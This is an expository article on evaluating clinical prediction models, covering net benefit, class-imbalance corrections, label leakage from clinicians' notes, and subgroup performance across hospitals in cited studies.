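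A well-calibrated model may still fail to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If 8% of 1,000 patients die, a model that gives every patient a risk of 8% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives them all the same risk.

### Deriving net benefit

Let B be the benefit of flagging a patient who is going to die, compared with missing that patient, and let H be the harm of a false alarm. If a patient's risk is p, flagging that patient does more good than harm on average when

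p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, so H/B = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 10% therefore means that one missed death is as bad as nine false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, it is as bad as about 2.3 false alarms.

For all the patients together, the flags are worth (true positives × B) − (false positives × H). Dividing by B and by the number of patients N gives

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

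Model B has 56 true positives and 138 false positives. If missing a death is as bad as nine false alarms, its net benefit is (56 − 138/9)/1,000, or +0.041. This is as good as correctly predicting 41 deaths per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. If missing a death is only as bad as 7/3 false alarms, its net benefit is (56 − 138 × 3/7)/1,000, or −0.003.

| Patients flagged | Deaths found | False alarms | Net benefit at 9 to 1 | Net benefit at 7/3 to 1 |
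|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 50 at highest risk | 30 | 20 | +0.028 | +0.021 |
| The 194 Model B flags | 56 | 138 | +0.041 | −0.003 |
| Everybody | 80 | 920 | −0.022 | −0.314 |

A model is worth using only if it does better than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody. If one true positive is worth 7/3 false alarms, Model B's 194 flags do slightly more harm than good. The hospital can still use the model by raising the threshold to 30% and flagging only the 50 patients with a calibrated risk of 60%, which gives a net benefit of +0.021.

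People disagree about how bad each kind of error is. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5%, which means accepting 19 false alarms per cancer found, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. Researchers therefore plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds, with lines for flagging everybody and nobody.

The four cells determine the range of harm ratios for which a fixed set of flags is worth having. Model B finds 56 deaths and raises 138 false alarms, or 2.5 per death found. Flagging everybody would find the other 24 deaths but raise 782 more false alarms, or 33 per additional death. So Model B's flags are better than flagging nobody or everybody if a missed death is between 2.5 and 33 times as harmful as a false alarm.

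The same calculation for GPT-4o's predictions of death in kidney failure supports the statisticians' objection. At the cohort's real prevalence, using the model is better than flagging nobody only if a missed death is worth more than 3.9 false alarms, and better than flagging everybody only if it is worth less than about 7.7. If intensive care doctors consider a missed death as bad as nine false alarms, they would do better to treat every patient as high-risk than to use the model, even though its recall is 93%.

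Ranking methods by net benefit can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. In the cancer patients studied by Zhan and colleagues, adding similar patients to the prompt raised accuracy, and fitted thresholds raised it further. But if one missed death counts as much as nine false alarms, net benefit is highest for the note alone, at 0.111, and falls to 0.075 with similar patients and 0.056 with the fitted thresholds.

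### The burden of alerts

Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight, but the tenth call of a nurse's shift may be more of a burden than the first. If the hospital in the running example discharges 1,000 patients a month, Model B flags between six and seven patients a day, about two of whom will die. That number seems manageable for one nurse making phone calls, but it would be a lot for a team that offers each flagged patient an hour's consultation.

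If staff can follow up only 50 patients a month, the practical choice is the top group in the table. This lowers net benefit from +0.041 to +0.028 at 9 to 1, and the difference measures the value of having more staff.

Alarm fatigue also reduces the value of correct flags. If staff ignored a third of all flags at random, true positives, false positives and Model B's net benefit would all fall by a third. An evaluation on past records can't detect this because nobody acted on the flags.

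The number of extra false alarms per extra patient found is a simple measure of the burden. For KAMELEON, switching from the neural network to the balanced random forest adds about seven false alarms for each additional readmission found. A hospital can judge whether that is acceptable more easily than it can judge a drop in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.80.

### Weights, resampling and thresholds

Many developers try to raise recall by changing how the model learns, most commonly with class weighting or resampling. Both methods usually train the model as if the two outcomes were equally common.

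Class weighting multiplies the loss for each patient with the outcome by a number w. In the running example, a weight of 920/80, or 11.5, makes the 80 deaths count as much as the 920 survivors. The model then learns odds of death 11.5 times as high. In the second group of the calibration table, 18 patients died and 188 survived. After weighting, the 18 deaths count as 207, so the prediction that fits best is 207/(207 + 188), or 52%, instead of 9%. The "inflated" column shows the effect on all four groups.

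Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss:

- Random oversampling copies patients who died, chosen at random, until there are 920 of them. On average this has the same effect as a weight of 11.5.
- Random undersampling discards 840 of the 920 survivors. It shifts the odds just as much, but leaves only 160 patients to learn from.
- SMOTE invents new patients. It picks a patient who died and one of the most similar patients who also died, and creates a patient at a random point between them. From a 70-year-old with a heart rate of 90 and an 80-year-old with a heart rate of 110, it might create a 73-year-old with a heart rate of 96. There is no obvious way to do this with two discharge summaries.

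Moving the threshold changes neither the training nor the predicted risks. A score of 0.5 after weighting is odds of 1, which corresponds to odds of 1/11.5 before weighting, or a risk of 8%. A hospital that flags patients at 8% on the original risks therefore flags the same 400 people as one that flags them at 50% on the inflated risks. If training works perfectly, a lower threshold can achieve everything that weighting and resampling do.

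They can do harm, though, if someone treats the inflated risks as accurate. A hospital that wants to flag everyone with a risk of at least 10% would flag all 1,000 patients, for a net benefit of −0.022 instead of +0.041.

### Evidence that these corrections distort risks

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on coded data with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Their data covered 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumor, 20% of whom had cancer. They trained models on four fifths of the women, with and without resampling.

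AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without correction for class imbalance. Without correction, at a threshold of 0.5, recall was about 30% and specificity was 96%. Resampling raised recall to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity to between 74% and 78%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the outcome's prevalence in the training data, gave similar results without resampling.

The resampled models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. The training data had 4.2 women without cancer for each woman with it, so balancing the two groups should multiply the predicted odds by 4.2. The published calibration figures imply that the models overestimated the odds by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. At thresholds of 30% or higher, the models' net benefit was negative, so referring nobody would have been better than following them.

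In simulations with a prevalence of 1%, the overestimation was far worse, at about 90 times the true odds or more. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that overestimation could easily be corrected by subtracting a constant, fitted on the original data, from the log-odds. This brought the average risk back to almost exactly the right level. They conclude that resampling followed by this correction is worthwhile only if resampling improves the ranking, which it didn't do in their simulations.

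*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and to more flexible models, including neural networks and several based on decision trees. The data were again coded or tabular. Oversampling lowered AUROC by 0.002 and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01, while undersampling did not change it significantly. All three methods made the predicted risks less accurate on average.

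For death within 48 hours in intensive care, for example, undersampling barely changed AUROC (0.88 instead of 0.89), but it worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, from 0.034 to 0.155. Giving every patient the same predicted risk, the prevalence of 4.6%, would score 0.044, so the undersampled model's risk estimates were less accurate than a constant prediction.

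The one exception to the AUROC results was predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered AUPRC and made the predicted risks much less accurate. Andersen and colleagues tested resampling only to equal numbers, and acknowledge that a milder correction might do less damage.

Published studies of new resampling methods are a poor guide to whether resampling helps. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that new variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but that their advantage shrinks in independent studies with strong models and tuned thresholds. From a random sample of 300 applications, they estimate that 37% resample all the data before setting some aside for testing. Copies of the same patient can then end up in both the training and the test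 data, which makes the test too easy. Resampling the test data also changes the prevalence of the outcome, so the reported precision no longer applies to real patients.

### The reply from researchers who use corrections

Some evidence from language models seems to favor correcting for class imbalance. In *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2025) used MIMIC-III to predict death in intensive care, which occurred in 11.8% of 38,468 patients. Their model read coded data rewritten as sentences, along with clinical notes from the first 24 hours, though about 65% of the notes were missing. They gave deaths 7.5 times the weight of survivals, roughly the ratio of survivors to deaths.

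With weighting, recall was generally higher and specificity lower at the same threshold. Balanced accuracy was also higher at most thresholds. Ruan and colleagues conclude that weighting can help identify more critically ill patients.

This doesn't show that weighting improved the model. Weighting inflates every score, so at any given threshold the weighted model flags more patients and finds more deaths, even if it ranks patients no better. The inflated scores also explain the result for balanced accuracy, which should peak near a threshold of 12% (the prevalence) without weighting and near 50% with it. A comparison across all thresholds from 0 to 1 therefore favors the weighted model over most of the range. Comparing recall at equal specificity would be a fairer test.

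*A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing for each model the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. The paper is in effect a reply to van den Goorbergh and colleagues. Chen and colleagues object that the earlier study covered only logistic regression and tabular data, which is true. They also object that it relied on a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is only partly true, since it also used the prevalence as a threshold.

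Chen and colleagues agree that corrections don't help logistic regression on MIMIC-III's coded data. The encoder BERT did better with corrections, but its task was to recognise sentences describing a drug's harmful effect in published case reports rather than clinical notes. Of the 1,840 sentences in the test set, 171 described such an effect.

| BERT | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
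| No correction | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.743 | 0.970 |
| Class weighting | 0.791 | 0.728 | 0.758 | 0.971 |
| Random oversampling | 0.768 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.953 |
| Random undersampling | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.720 | 0.960 |

Class weighting found about 14 more of the sentences but raised about 17 more false alarms. AUROC barely changed, so lowering the threshold might have had the same effect. Oversampling found about ten more with hardly any additional false alarms, which lowering the threshold doesn't usually achieve, although its overall AUROC was lower. This result is uncertain because F1 varied by about 0.03 between training runs, nearly as much as the improvement of 0.037.

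Extra weight on the minority class could plausibly benefit neural networks. The work of Bachoc and colleagues suggests that a network can spend a long time near a solution that ignores this class, and the extra weight might help it move on sooner. Lowering the threshold can't recover differences between patients that the model never learned. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because standard software fits it until it reaches the best solution.

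But Chen and colleagues overstate the case when they call weighting and oversampling consistently beneficial for stronger models. Across the eight models in their tables, weighting improved F1 for three and oversampling for four, often by less than 0.01. They advise against undersampling and SMOTE. They didn't measure calibration, so their results don't contradict the finding that corrections distort predicted risks. A developer could use oversampling to train a better model and then recalibrate it, although Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration didn't fully undo the distortion.

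None of these studies tested a correction on a language model that predicts outcomes from notes alone and reported both calibration and recall at a chosen threshold. Until one does, the sensible default is to train on the original data, compare any correction with lowering the threshold, and check the predicted risks afterwards.

### How far the two camps disagree

People who want recall reported and people who want net benefit reported mostly need the same numbers. Net benefit can be written as

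prevalence × recall − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × t/(1 − t)

If a study reports recall, specificity and prevalence at the threshold a hospital would use, readers can calculate the net benefit of the model's flags for whatever harm ratio they think is right.

Net benefit alone doesn't determine recall. Suppose another model predicts 43 of the 80 deaths with 21 false alarms. At nine false alarms per missed death, its net benefit is 0.041, the same as Model B's, but its recall is 54% instead of 70%. It misses 13 more deaths than Model B and raises 117 fewer false alarms. The two models are equally good only if nine to one is the right ratio, so a hospital that isn't sure of the ratio would want to see the counts of missed deaths and false alarms.

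The disagreement is over whether recall should be a target or the main way to choose between models, and the statisticians are right that it should not. Even when a study also reports specificity, choosing between two models requires deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed death.

Their essential measures also assume that the model gives a risk. El Khettari and colleagues' prompted models answered only 1 or 0, so their calibration can't be plotted, and the four counts are nearly all the available evidence. Even when a model gives a calibrated risk, the hospital still has to decide whether, for example, a patient with a 12% risk of dying gets a phone call. Once it has set the threshold for calling, recall is the share of patients who die who would have got a call.

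## Notes that already contain the clinicians' conclusion

A death that a model predicts counts toward recall even if the clinicians already expected it. Suppose 50 of the 80 patients who die within 90 days in the running example already have a palliative care referral in their notes when Model B scores them.

| Patients who die | Number | Flagged by Model B | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral already in the notes | 50 | 48 | 96% |
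| No referral | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| All | 80 | 56 | 70% |

Overall recall is still 70%, but the model would catch 8 patients the hospital's staff had missed, not 56.

A note can give the answer away in three ways. The following invented sentences come from notes used to predict death in hospital:

- "Asystole at 04:10, resuscitation stopped at 04:38, family informed." The outcome has leaked into the text, and the prediction comes too late to use.
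- "Looks worse than this morning, cultures sent, ICU asked to review." A clinician has recorded a suspicion and the response to it. The note comes before the outcome, but someone has already noticed the problem.
- "Patient given wound care leaflet and advised to call the ward with any concerns." A day-surgery unit's software adds this line to every note, and nearly all the unit's patients survive. The clue would disappear if the unit changed its template.

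### Leaked outcomes

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used coded data instead of notes to show how much leakage can inflate results. They predicted death in hospital for each MIMIC-IV admission from that admission's diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalize only after discharge. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Of the 92 MIMIC studies they reviewed that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 had used the codes this way, despite a warning against it in MIMIC's documentation.

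Discharge summaries have the same problem when the outcome occurs before discharge. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item, because other timestamps can be earlier than when staff could see the information.

Leaks can also come from how researchers select the data. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of using records up to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but records of the whole stay for everyone else. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then reveal that a patient never had sepsis.

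### Suspicions and plans in the text

Removing late notes doesn't remove clinicians' expectations from the earlier ones. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to predict whether patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery, as 438 of 1,956 did. They had filtered the notes by time, but the encoder still relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "tomorrow". They then masked the most influential of these words in the training notes and retrained the model.

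Recall fell from 68% to 57%, precision rose from 61% to 66%, and AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained model found 11 fewer and raised about 14 fewer false alarms. It may still have used neighboring words to detect the plan. For example, in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the researchers masked only "tomorrow". They also didn't test masking random words, so some of the change may be unrelated to discharge plans.

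Cho and colleagues treat phrases such as "likely home tomorrow" as leakage but concede that some are legitimate planning. A surgeon who writes this is recording a judgement before the outcome. The study may have a real leak in how it selected notes. For patients who left the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery, but for longer stays they describe keeping notes up to two days before discharge. A note from the second day after surgery could therefore only belong to a patient who had stayed beyond the next day.

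In a companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), the same group combined masked notes with coded data. Three of four classifiers then flagged nobody at a threshold of 0.5, although their AUROCs were about 0.9. The researchers attribute this to the masking, but the prevalence seems to have changed too. After masking, 96% of unflagged patients did not have the outcome. Because these classifiers flagged nobody, that implies a prevalence of 4% among all patients, compared with 22% before masking. The lower prevalence alone could have pushed every score below 0.5.

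### The shortcut argument

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that recorded clinical judgement needs its own check even when every timestamp is correct. It is a viewpoint with no new data. Some of its best evidence comes from *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), a study of 42.9 million hospitalizations at 973 US hospitals.

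The researchers' models used demographics, information available at admission and the first day's billing charges. The charges list the tests and treatments a patient received but not the results, and the models had no vital signs or clinical notes. The researchers compared these models with published ones that used full records, including notes.

| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
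|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call these results close, but that overstates the similarity for death, where the charges model puts 11% of pairs in the wrong order and the full-record model 5%. The full-record models were also tested on different patients, from two hospitals. Still, the charges model's results show that a list of what clinicians did contains a lot of information about prognosis. The list can also mislead a model. If a doctor orders a test for a suspected dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may drop the suspicion, but the model may still count the order as a sign of high risk.

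Yang and colleagues want developers to answer two questions before deployment. Is the information the model relies on available when clinicians most need help? Has adequate testing shown that the model still performs well when that information changes or is missing? They argue that developers can't answer these questions with leakage checks, overall performance or external validation. If doctors at a second hospital order the same tests for the same reasons, the model could perform well there too, even if it doesn't work before doctors suspect a problem.

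They also show how a model can seem to give early warning when it doesn't:

time from alert to recorded event = time from alert to recognition + time from recognition to recorded event

Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures at 10:00, the model reads the order and raises an alert at 11:00, and the record shows sepsis at 18:00. The alert comes seven hours before the recorded sepsis but one hour after the doctor suspected it. If the doctor's suspicions were always right, a model that repeated them would have perfect recall and specificity but add nothing to what the doctor already believed.

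Clinicians' actions can also affect the outcome label. If the label depends on someone ordering a test or starting treatment, a case that nobody suspected may count as negative. Death is a clearer outcome, but treatment can prevent it. If the model flags a patient whom doctors recognize as deteriorating and then save, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

### Templates and copied text

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which clinicians had written only 18% of the text. Another 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. Copying makes it harder to check when a clinician first suspected something, because a note dated today may repeat a suspicion from last week.

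The program TRACE uses the record system's log of the templates and earlier notes used to write each note. It matches those sources to the finished note, deletes template passages of at least 50 characters and keeps only the first copy of repeated passages. Where there is no log, it treats a sentence or paragraph found in more than five patients' notes as a template. In a sample of 1,000 patients, mostly from Stanford, TRACE removed 47% of the text.

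Removing the duplicated text changed AUROC by less than 0.005 for predicting postpartum hemorrhage and for predicting readmission at two hospitals. At the chosen thresholds, however, recall rose for readmission and fell for hemorrhage, and specificity changed in the opposite direction in each case.

This suggests that long duplicated passages weren't an important shortcut in these tasks. Shorter passages could still be, since TRACE can leave tick boxes and brief form entries in place. TRACE also keeps the first copy of a clinician's suspicion, which is appropriate if the aim is only to shorten the record.

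Repetition can also make a forecast look better than it is. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) predicted the next day's answers on intensive care assessment forms, rather than free text. Their models did not consistently outperform simple rules based mainly on repeating the previous day's answers. Clinicians could see those answers when filling in the new form, so some of the repetition may reflect how they document rather than how stable the patients were.

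### Suppressing artefacts inside a model

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tried to stop encoders from using formatting and other artefacts to predict death within 30 days of discharge for intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. The data contained 49,832 discharge notes and about 1,830 deaths, and excluded patients who died in hospital or went to hospice.

Their method, concept-guided fine-tuning, has four steps:

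1. Train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the encoder's internal numbers from a dictionary of 8,192 features. Only 64 features are active for each token in the standard version, which encourages each feature to represent one recognizable thing.
2. Show a language model the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly, and ask it what they have in common and whether it relates to mortality.
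3. Repeat this three times. Mark a feature as an artefact only if all three answers attribute it to formatting or to the removal of patients' identities, and none relates it to mortality.
4. Subtract the marked features from the encoder's internal numbers while fine-tuning the later layers.

The subtraction is

new numbers = original numbers − sum of (feature's activation × feature's direction)

where the sum covers only the marked features. The suppressed features responded to things like line breaks, semicolons and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. One responded to ticked boxes, including the answer to a question about whether services had been considered. That answer could be clinically meaningful, so the language model's labels need checking by clinicians.

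The table shows two of the eight main comparisons. The ClinicalBERT here is a different model from the one by Huang and colleagues.

| Model | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at fitted threshold | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 | 0.231 |
| ClinicalBERT, artefacts suppressed | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 | 0.246 |
| Clinical-Longformer, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.856 | 0.243 |
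| Clinical-Longformer, artefacts suppressed | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.853 | 0.252 |

Suppression significantly improved F1 at a threshold of 0.5 in five of the eight comparisons. With thresholds fitted on validation data, none of the eight improvements was significant, so much of the apparent gain came from moving the scores relative to 0.5. AUROC improved significantly in four comparisons and AUPRC in none.

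The ranking did improve for ClinicalBERT, but deleting the artefacts from the text before training raised its AUROC almost as much, to 0.855. Deletion didn't raise AUROC in the other three set-ups, so neither method is reliably better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Mu and Chen don't report recall, and very different recall values are consistent with their F1 scores. The test set contained about 270 deaths. An F1 of about 0.30 could mean finding 160 of them with 650 false alarms, or 60 of them with 80 false alarms. Suppression usually brought the predicted risks closer to the outcomes, but even the best Brier score, 0.051, was worse than the 0.035 from giving every patient the average risk. Giving deaths extra weight during training probably inflated the predicted risks.

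The notes still contained clinicians' judgement after the artefacts were removed. "Palliative care" was among the features that most increased the predicted risk of death, and independent walking was among those that most reduced it. The notes often recorded walking in a standard template line, "activity status: ambulatory - independent". A clinician fills in that line, so a rule that deleted all template text would also delete important information about the patient.

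### When recorded judgement is useful

A model can reasonably use clinicians' judgement to help decide whom to follow up first. A doctor may write "poor prognosis, family aware" while a nurse schedules next week's calls, and a model that collects such remarks from hundreds of notes could help the nurse. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that quantifying a risk clinicians already suspect can be valuable. Yang and colleagues also accept this for ranking patients by risk where the usual tests and notes are available.

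This is a good reason to keep such information in a follow-up model, but a correct flag isn't necessarily useful. If the 50 patients with palliative care referrals would get the same follow-up without Model B, its flags help only the other 8 patients whose deaths it predicts. Net benefit then falls from +0.041 to −0.007, assuming that all 138 false alarms still take up staff time and that a missed death is as bad as nine false alarms. More of the original benefit remains if referrals often get lost and the flags prompt someone to act on them.

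A follow-up model also depends on clinicians continuing to write down their concerns. It may do worst on a busy ward where nobody has had time to assess the patient properly, which is where a hospital might most want help.

### Measuring recall before recognition

To find out whether a model can detect what clinicians haven't yet noticed, researchers can score only the notes written before recognition and report recall there. They first need an observable sign of recognition. Yang and colleagues suggest several:

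- A written suspicion may be the earliest sign, but clinicians don't record every suspicion.
- An order for a test has a clearer time, but may be routine.
- The start of treatment is usually later.
- Diagnosis codes may appear days later.

Researchers should choose the sign before running the test and repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives.

Cutting off each record when clinicians recognize the condition can create a new leak, because those patients would have shorter records than the rest. It is safer to score everyone at the same times, such as 12 and 24 hours after admission, using only text already stored by then. At each time, researchers would leave out patients whose condition clinicians had already recognized, and report how many. They would then give recall and specificity for the rest, at the threshold the hospital intends to use.

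*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Brann, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this test. The model read nurses' triage notes along with vital signs and other data from four emergency departments. The researchers counted staff as having started sepsis screening if they ordered a screening set or a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage.

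| Patients with sepsis | Number | Flagged at triage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening started | 1,671 | 1,630 | 97.5% |
| Screening not started | 2,150 | 1,635 | 76% |
| All | 3,821 | 3,265 | 85% |

The model identified 76% of sepsis cases among patients whom staff hadn't started screening, which is evidence that it could add to staff's own judgment. Obvious sepsis is easier for both nurses and models to recognize, so the gap in recall between the two groups doesn't prove that the model copied the nurses' suspicions. The model also flagged 15% of patients without sepsis, and its overall precision was 18%. If nearly all the false alarms were among unscreened patients, precision in that group was only about 9%.

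Recall also depends on how much warning the hospital needs. Brann and colleagues combined the triage model with a second one that added laboratory results. Together, the models identified 68% of sepsis cases at least one hour before the first order for intravenous antibiotics, but only 36% at least three hours before. These figures also include cases where nobody ordered antibiotics within 12 hours.

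Sepsis models don't always perform much worse when evaluated only on predictions made before clinicians recognize sepsis. Yang and colleagues cite an early Epic sepsis model whose AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 after excluding predictions made once treatment planning had begun. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, however, using only predictions made before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics lowered another model's AUROC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. Under one of those two, an earlier cut-off, the first lactate order, reduced AUROC to 0.75 but raised AUPRC to 0.38. The conclusion can therefore depend on which order is treated as the sign of recognition. The cut-off also changes the prevalence of sepsis in the evaluation data, so AUPRC and precision aren't directly comparable with and without it.

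Zhan and colleagues partly applied this test to deaths after discharge by leaving out hospice patients, but other patients' summaries may still record that doctors expected them to die. A fuller test needs many unrecognized deaths. If a model identifies 8 out of only 30, its recall is 27%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 44%.

Even a good result wouldn't prove that the model detected a patient's decline before the staff did, since a doctor may have worried for hours without writing it down. To support the claim that the model was first, Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers judge whether a decline was recognizable at each point, seeing only the record up to that point and not the model's output. Researchers could then compare the time of the alert with the reviewers' judgement and with the first sign that staff had recognized the problem.

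## Differences between patient groups and hospitals within one health system

In the running example, Model B's recall of 70% could come from predicting 40 of 50 deaths at one hospital and 16 of 30 at another. Recall would then be 80% at the first hospital and 53% at the second, but staff at either hospital could not tell this from the overall figure.

Subgroup performance is recall, AUROC or another measure calculated separately for one group of patients or one hospital. All the groups and hospitals discussed here are represented in the models' training data. Predicting outcomes at hospitals that supplied no training data is a separate and harder problem.

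### ClinicLLM at four hospitals

*Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested ClinicLLM, an encoder with 109 million parameters that predicts readmission within 30 days from admission notes. The model is tiny by the standards of late 2026, but the study reports results separately by hospital, insurance, race, age and illness.

ClinicLLM started from NYUTron, a model that Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained on 7.2 million notes from the four NYU Langone hospitals in New York (*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, 2023). Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned NYUTron on 161,773 admission notes with readmission labels, using at most 512 tokens of each note. They tested the resulting model on notes from new patients admitted between July and December 2021, after the training period. Its AUROC was 0.736 overall but varied a lot between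 hospitals.

| | Training notes | Readmission rate | AUROC | AUROC after local fine-tuning | Calibration error before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 102,275 | 14.8% | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 / 0.12 |
| Hospital 2 | 51,545 | 13.7% | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Hospital 3 | 4,502 | 9.7% | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 / 0.08 |
| Hospital 4 | 3,451 | 14.4% | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 / 0.22 |

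At Hospital 4 the model ranked patients about as well as random guessing. The study doesn't report how many test notes came from each hospital. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, it had about 440, about 63 of them followed by a readmission. The 95% interval around its AUROC would then run from about 0.43 to 0.59, so chance is unlikely to explain the poor result.

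The calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate among patients with similar predictions. At Hospital 4 it was 42 percentage points. Only about 14% of patients there returned, so most of the gap must come from predicted risks that were too high. If the whole system used one threshold, staff at Hospital 4 could expect many flags and learn almost nothing from them.

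On an easier test, which used a random sample of notes from the training period, the same model had an AUROC of 0.709 at Hospital 4. That test alone would not have shown the model's poor performance there on later, new patients. For those patients, AUROC was about 0.20 lower at Hospital 4, compared with 0.03 lower across the whole system.

The amount of training data does not seem to fully explain the model's lower AUROC at Hospital 4. Hospital 4 supplied only 2% of the training notes, but Hospital 3 supplied hardly more, and the model's AUROC there was 0.699. When Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, it still did better at Hospital 1. The writing at Hospital 4 was not unusual, since the model guessed hidden words in the notes about equally well at all four hospitals.

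They also sorted the notes into four clusters and found that age, number of chronic illnesses and note length best distinguished the clusters. They present these as leading factors in the model's uneven performance. But the analysis only shows how the clusters differ, since it didn't use the model's errors.

### What local fine-tuning achieved

The researchers tried three ways to improve the weaker results. Local fine-tuning, which trains a separate copy of the model on each hospital's own notes, worked best. At Hospital 4, it raised AUROC by 0.06, to 0.572, which is still poor. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 11.74%, which is the relative change. The gain is also uncertain because there were so few test patients.

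The improvement in calibration at Hospital 3 is more impressive. Training on 4,502 local notes instead of 161,773 notes from all hospitals cut the calibration error from 0.27 to 0.08. NYUTron showed a similar benefit from local training in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Fine-tuning on a hospital's own notes gave a higher AUROC there than fine-tuning on the other hospital's notes.

For the two small hospitals, Rahman and colleagues also tried training on similar notes from the rest of the system, which gave each hospital more than 100,000 examples. AUROC rose by about 0.04 at both hospitals on the random sample but fell at both on later patients, to 0.679 at Hospital 3 and 0.500 at Hospital 4. Training a separate model for each of the four clusters lowered AUROC everywhere except Hospital 3, where it rose by less than 0.01.

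### Age, insurance and race

The single model trained on all four hospitals also performed unevenly across groups of patients.

| Group | Training notes | Readmission rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 24,147 | 4.5% | 0.752 |
| 18 to 35 | 16,707 | 8.5% | 0.808 |
| 35 to 60 | 40,937 | 11.3% | 0.747 |
| Over 60 | 79,858 | 20.0% | 0.648 |
| Government insurance | 54,705 | 20.3% | 0.652 |
| Private insurance | 105,328 | 11.2% | 0.764 |
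| Self-pay | 1,257 | 6.3% | 0.778 |
| Other insurance | 483 | 16.8% | 0.640 |
| White | 89,273 | 14.4% | 0.727 |
| Black | 19,207 | 15.8% | 0.717 |
| Asian | 16,592 | 23.0% | 0.766 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1,068 | 7.2% | 0.813 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 704 | 9.2% | 0.578 |
| Race unknown | 34,929 | 14.0% | 0.751 |

Half of the training notes came from patients over 60, so a shortage of examples can't explain why the model's rankings were least accurate for them among the four age groups. By the rates in the table, these patients account for about 69% of all readmissions, so the model was weakest on the patients a readmission program would mostly serve.

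This is partly because a high AUROC is easier to reach in a population of mixed ages. A model that used only age would usually be right to rank a 75-year-old above a 25-year-old, but it would score 0.5 among people who are all 75. Within an older group, the model has to rely on subtler differences. Older patients with several illnesses also tended to have long notes, and the 512-token limit cut off more of their text.

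Models that don't read notes also perform worse for older and sicker patients. In *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality*, the AUROC for predicting death in people with kidney disease was 0.902 at ages 18 to 49 and 0.808 at age 80 and over. It also fell from 0.913 in the mildest stage of the disease to 0.785 in the most advanced stage studied.

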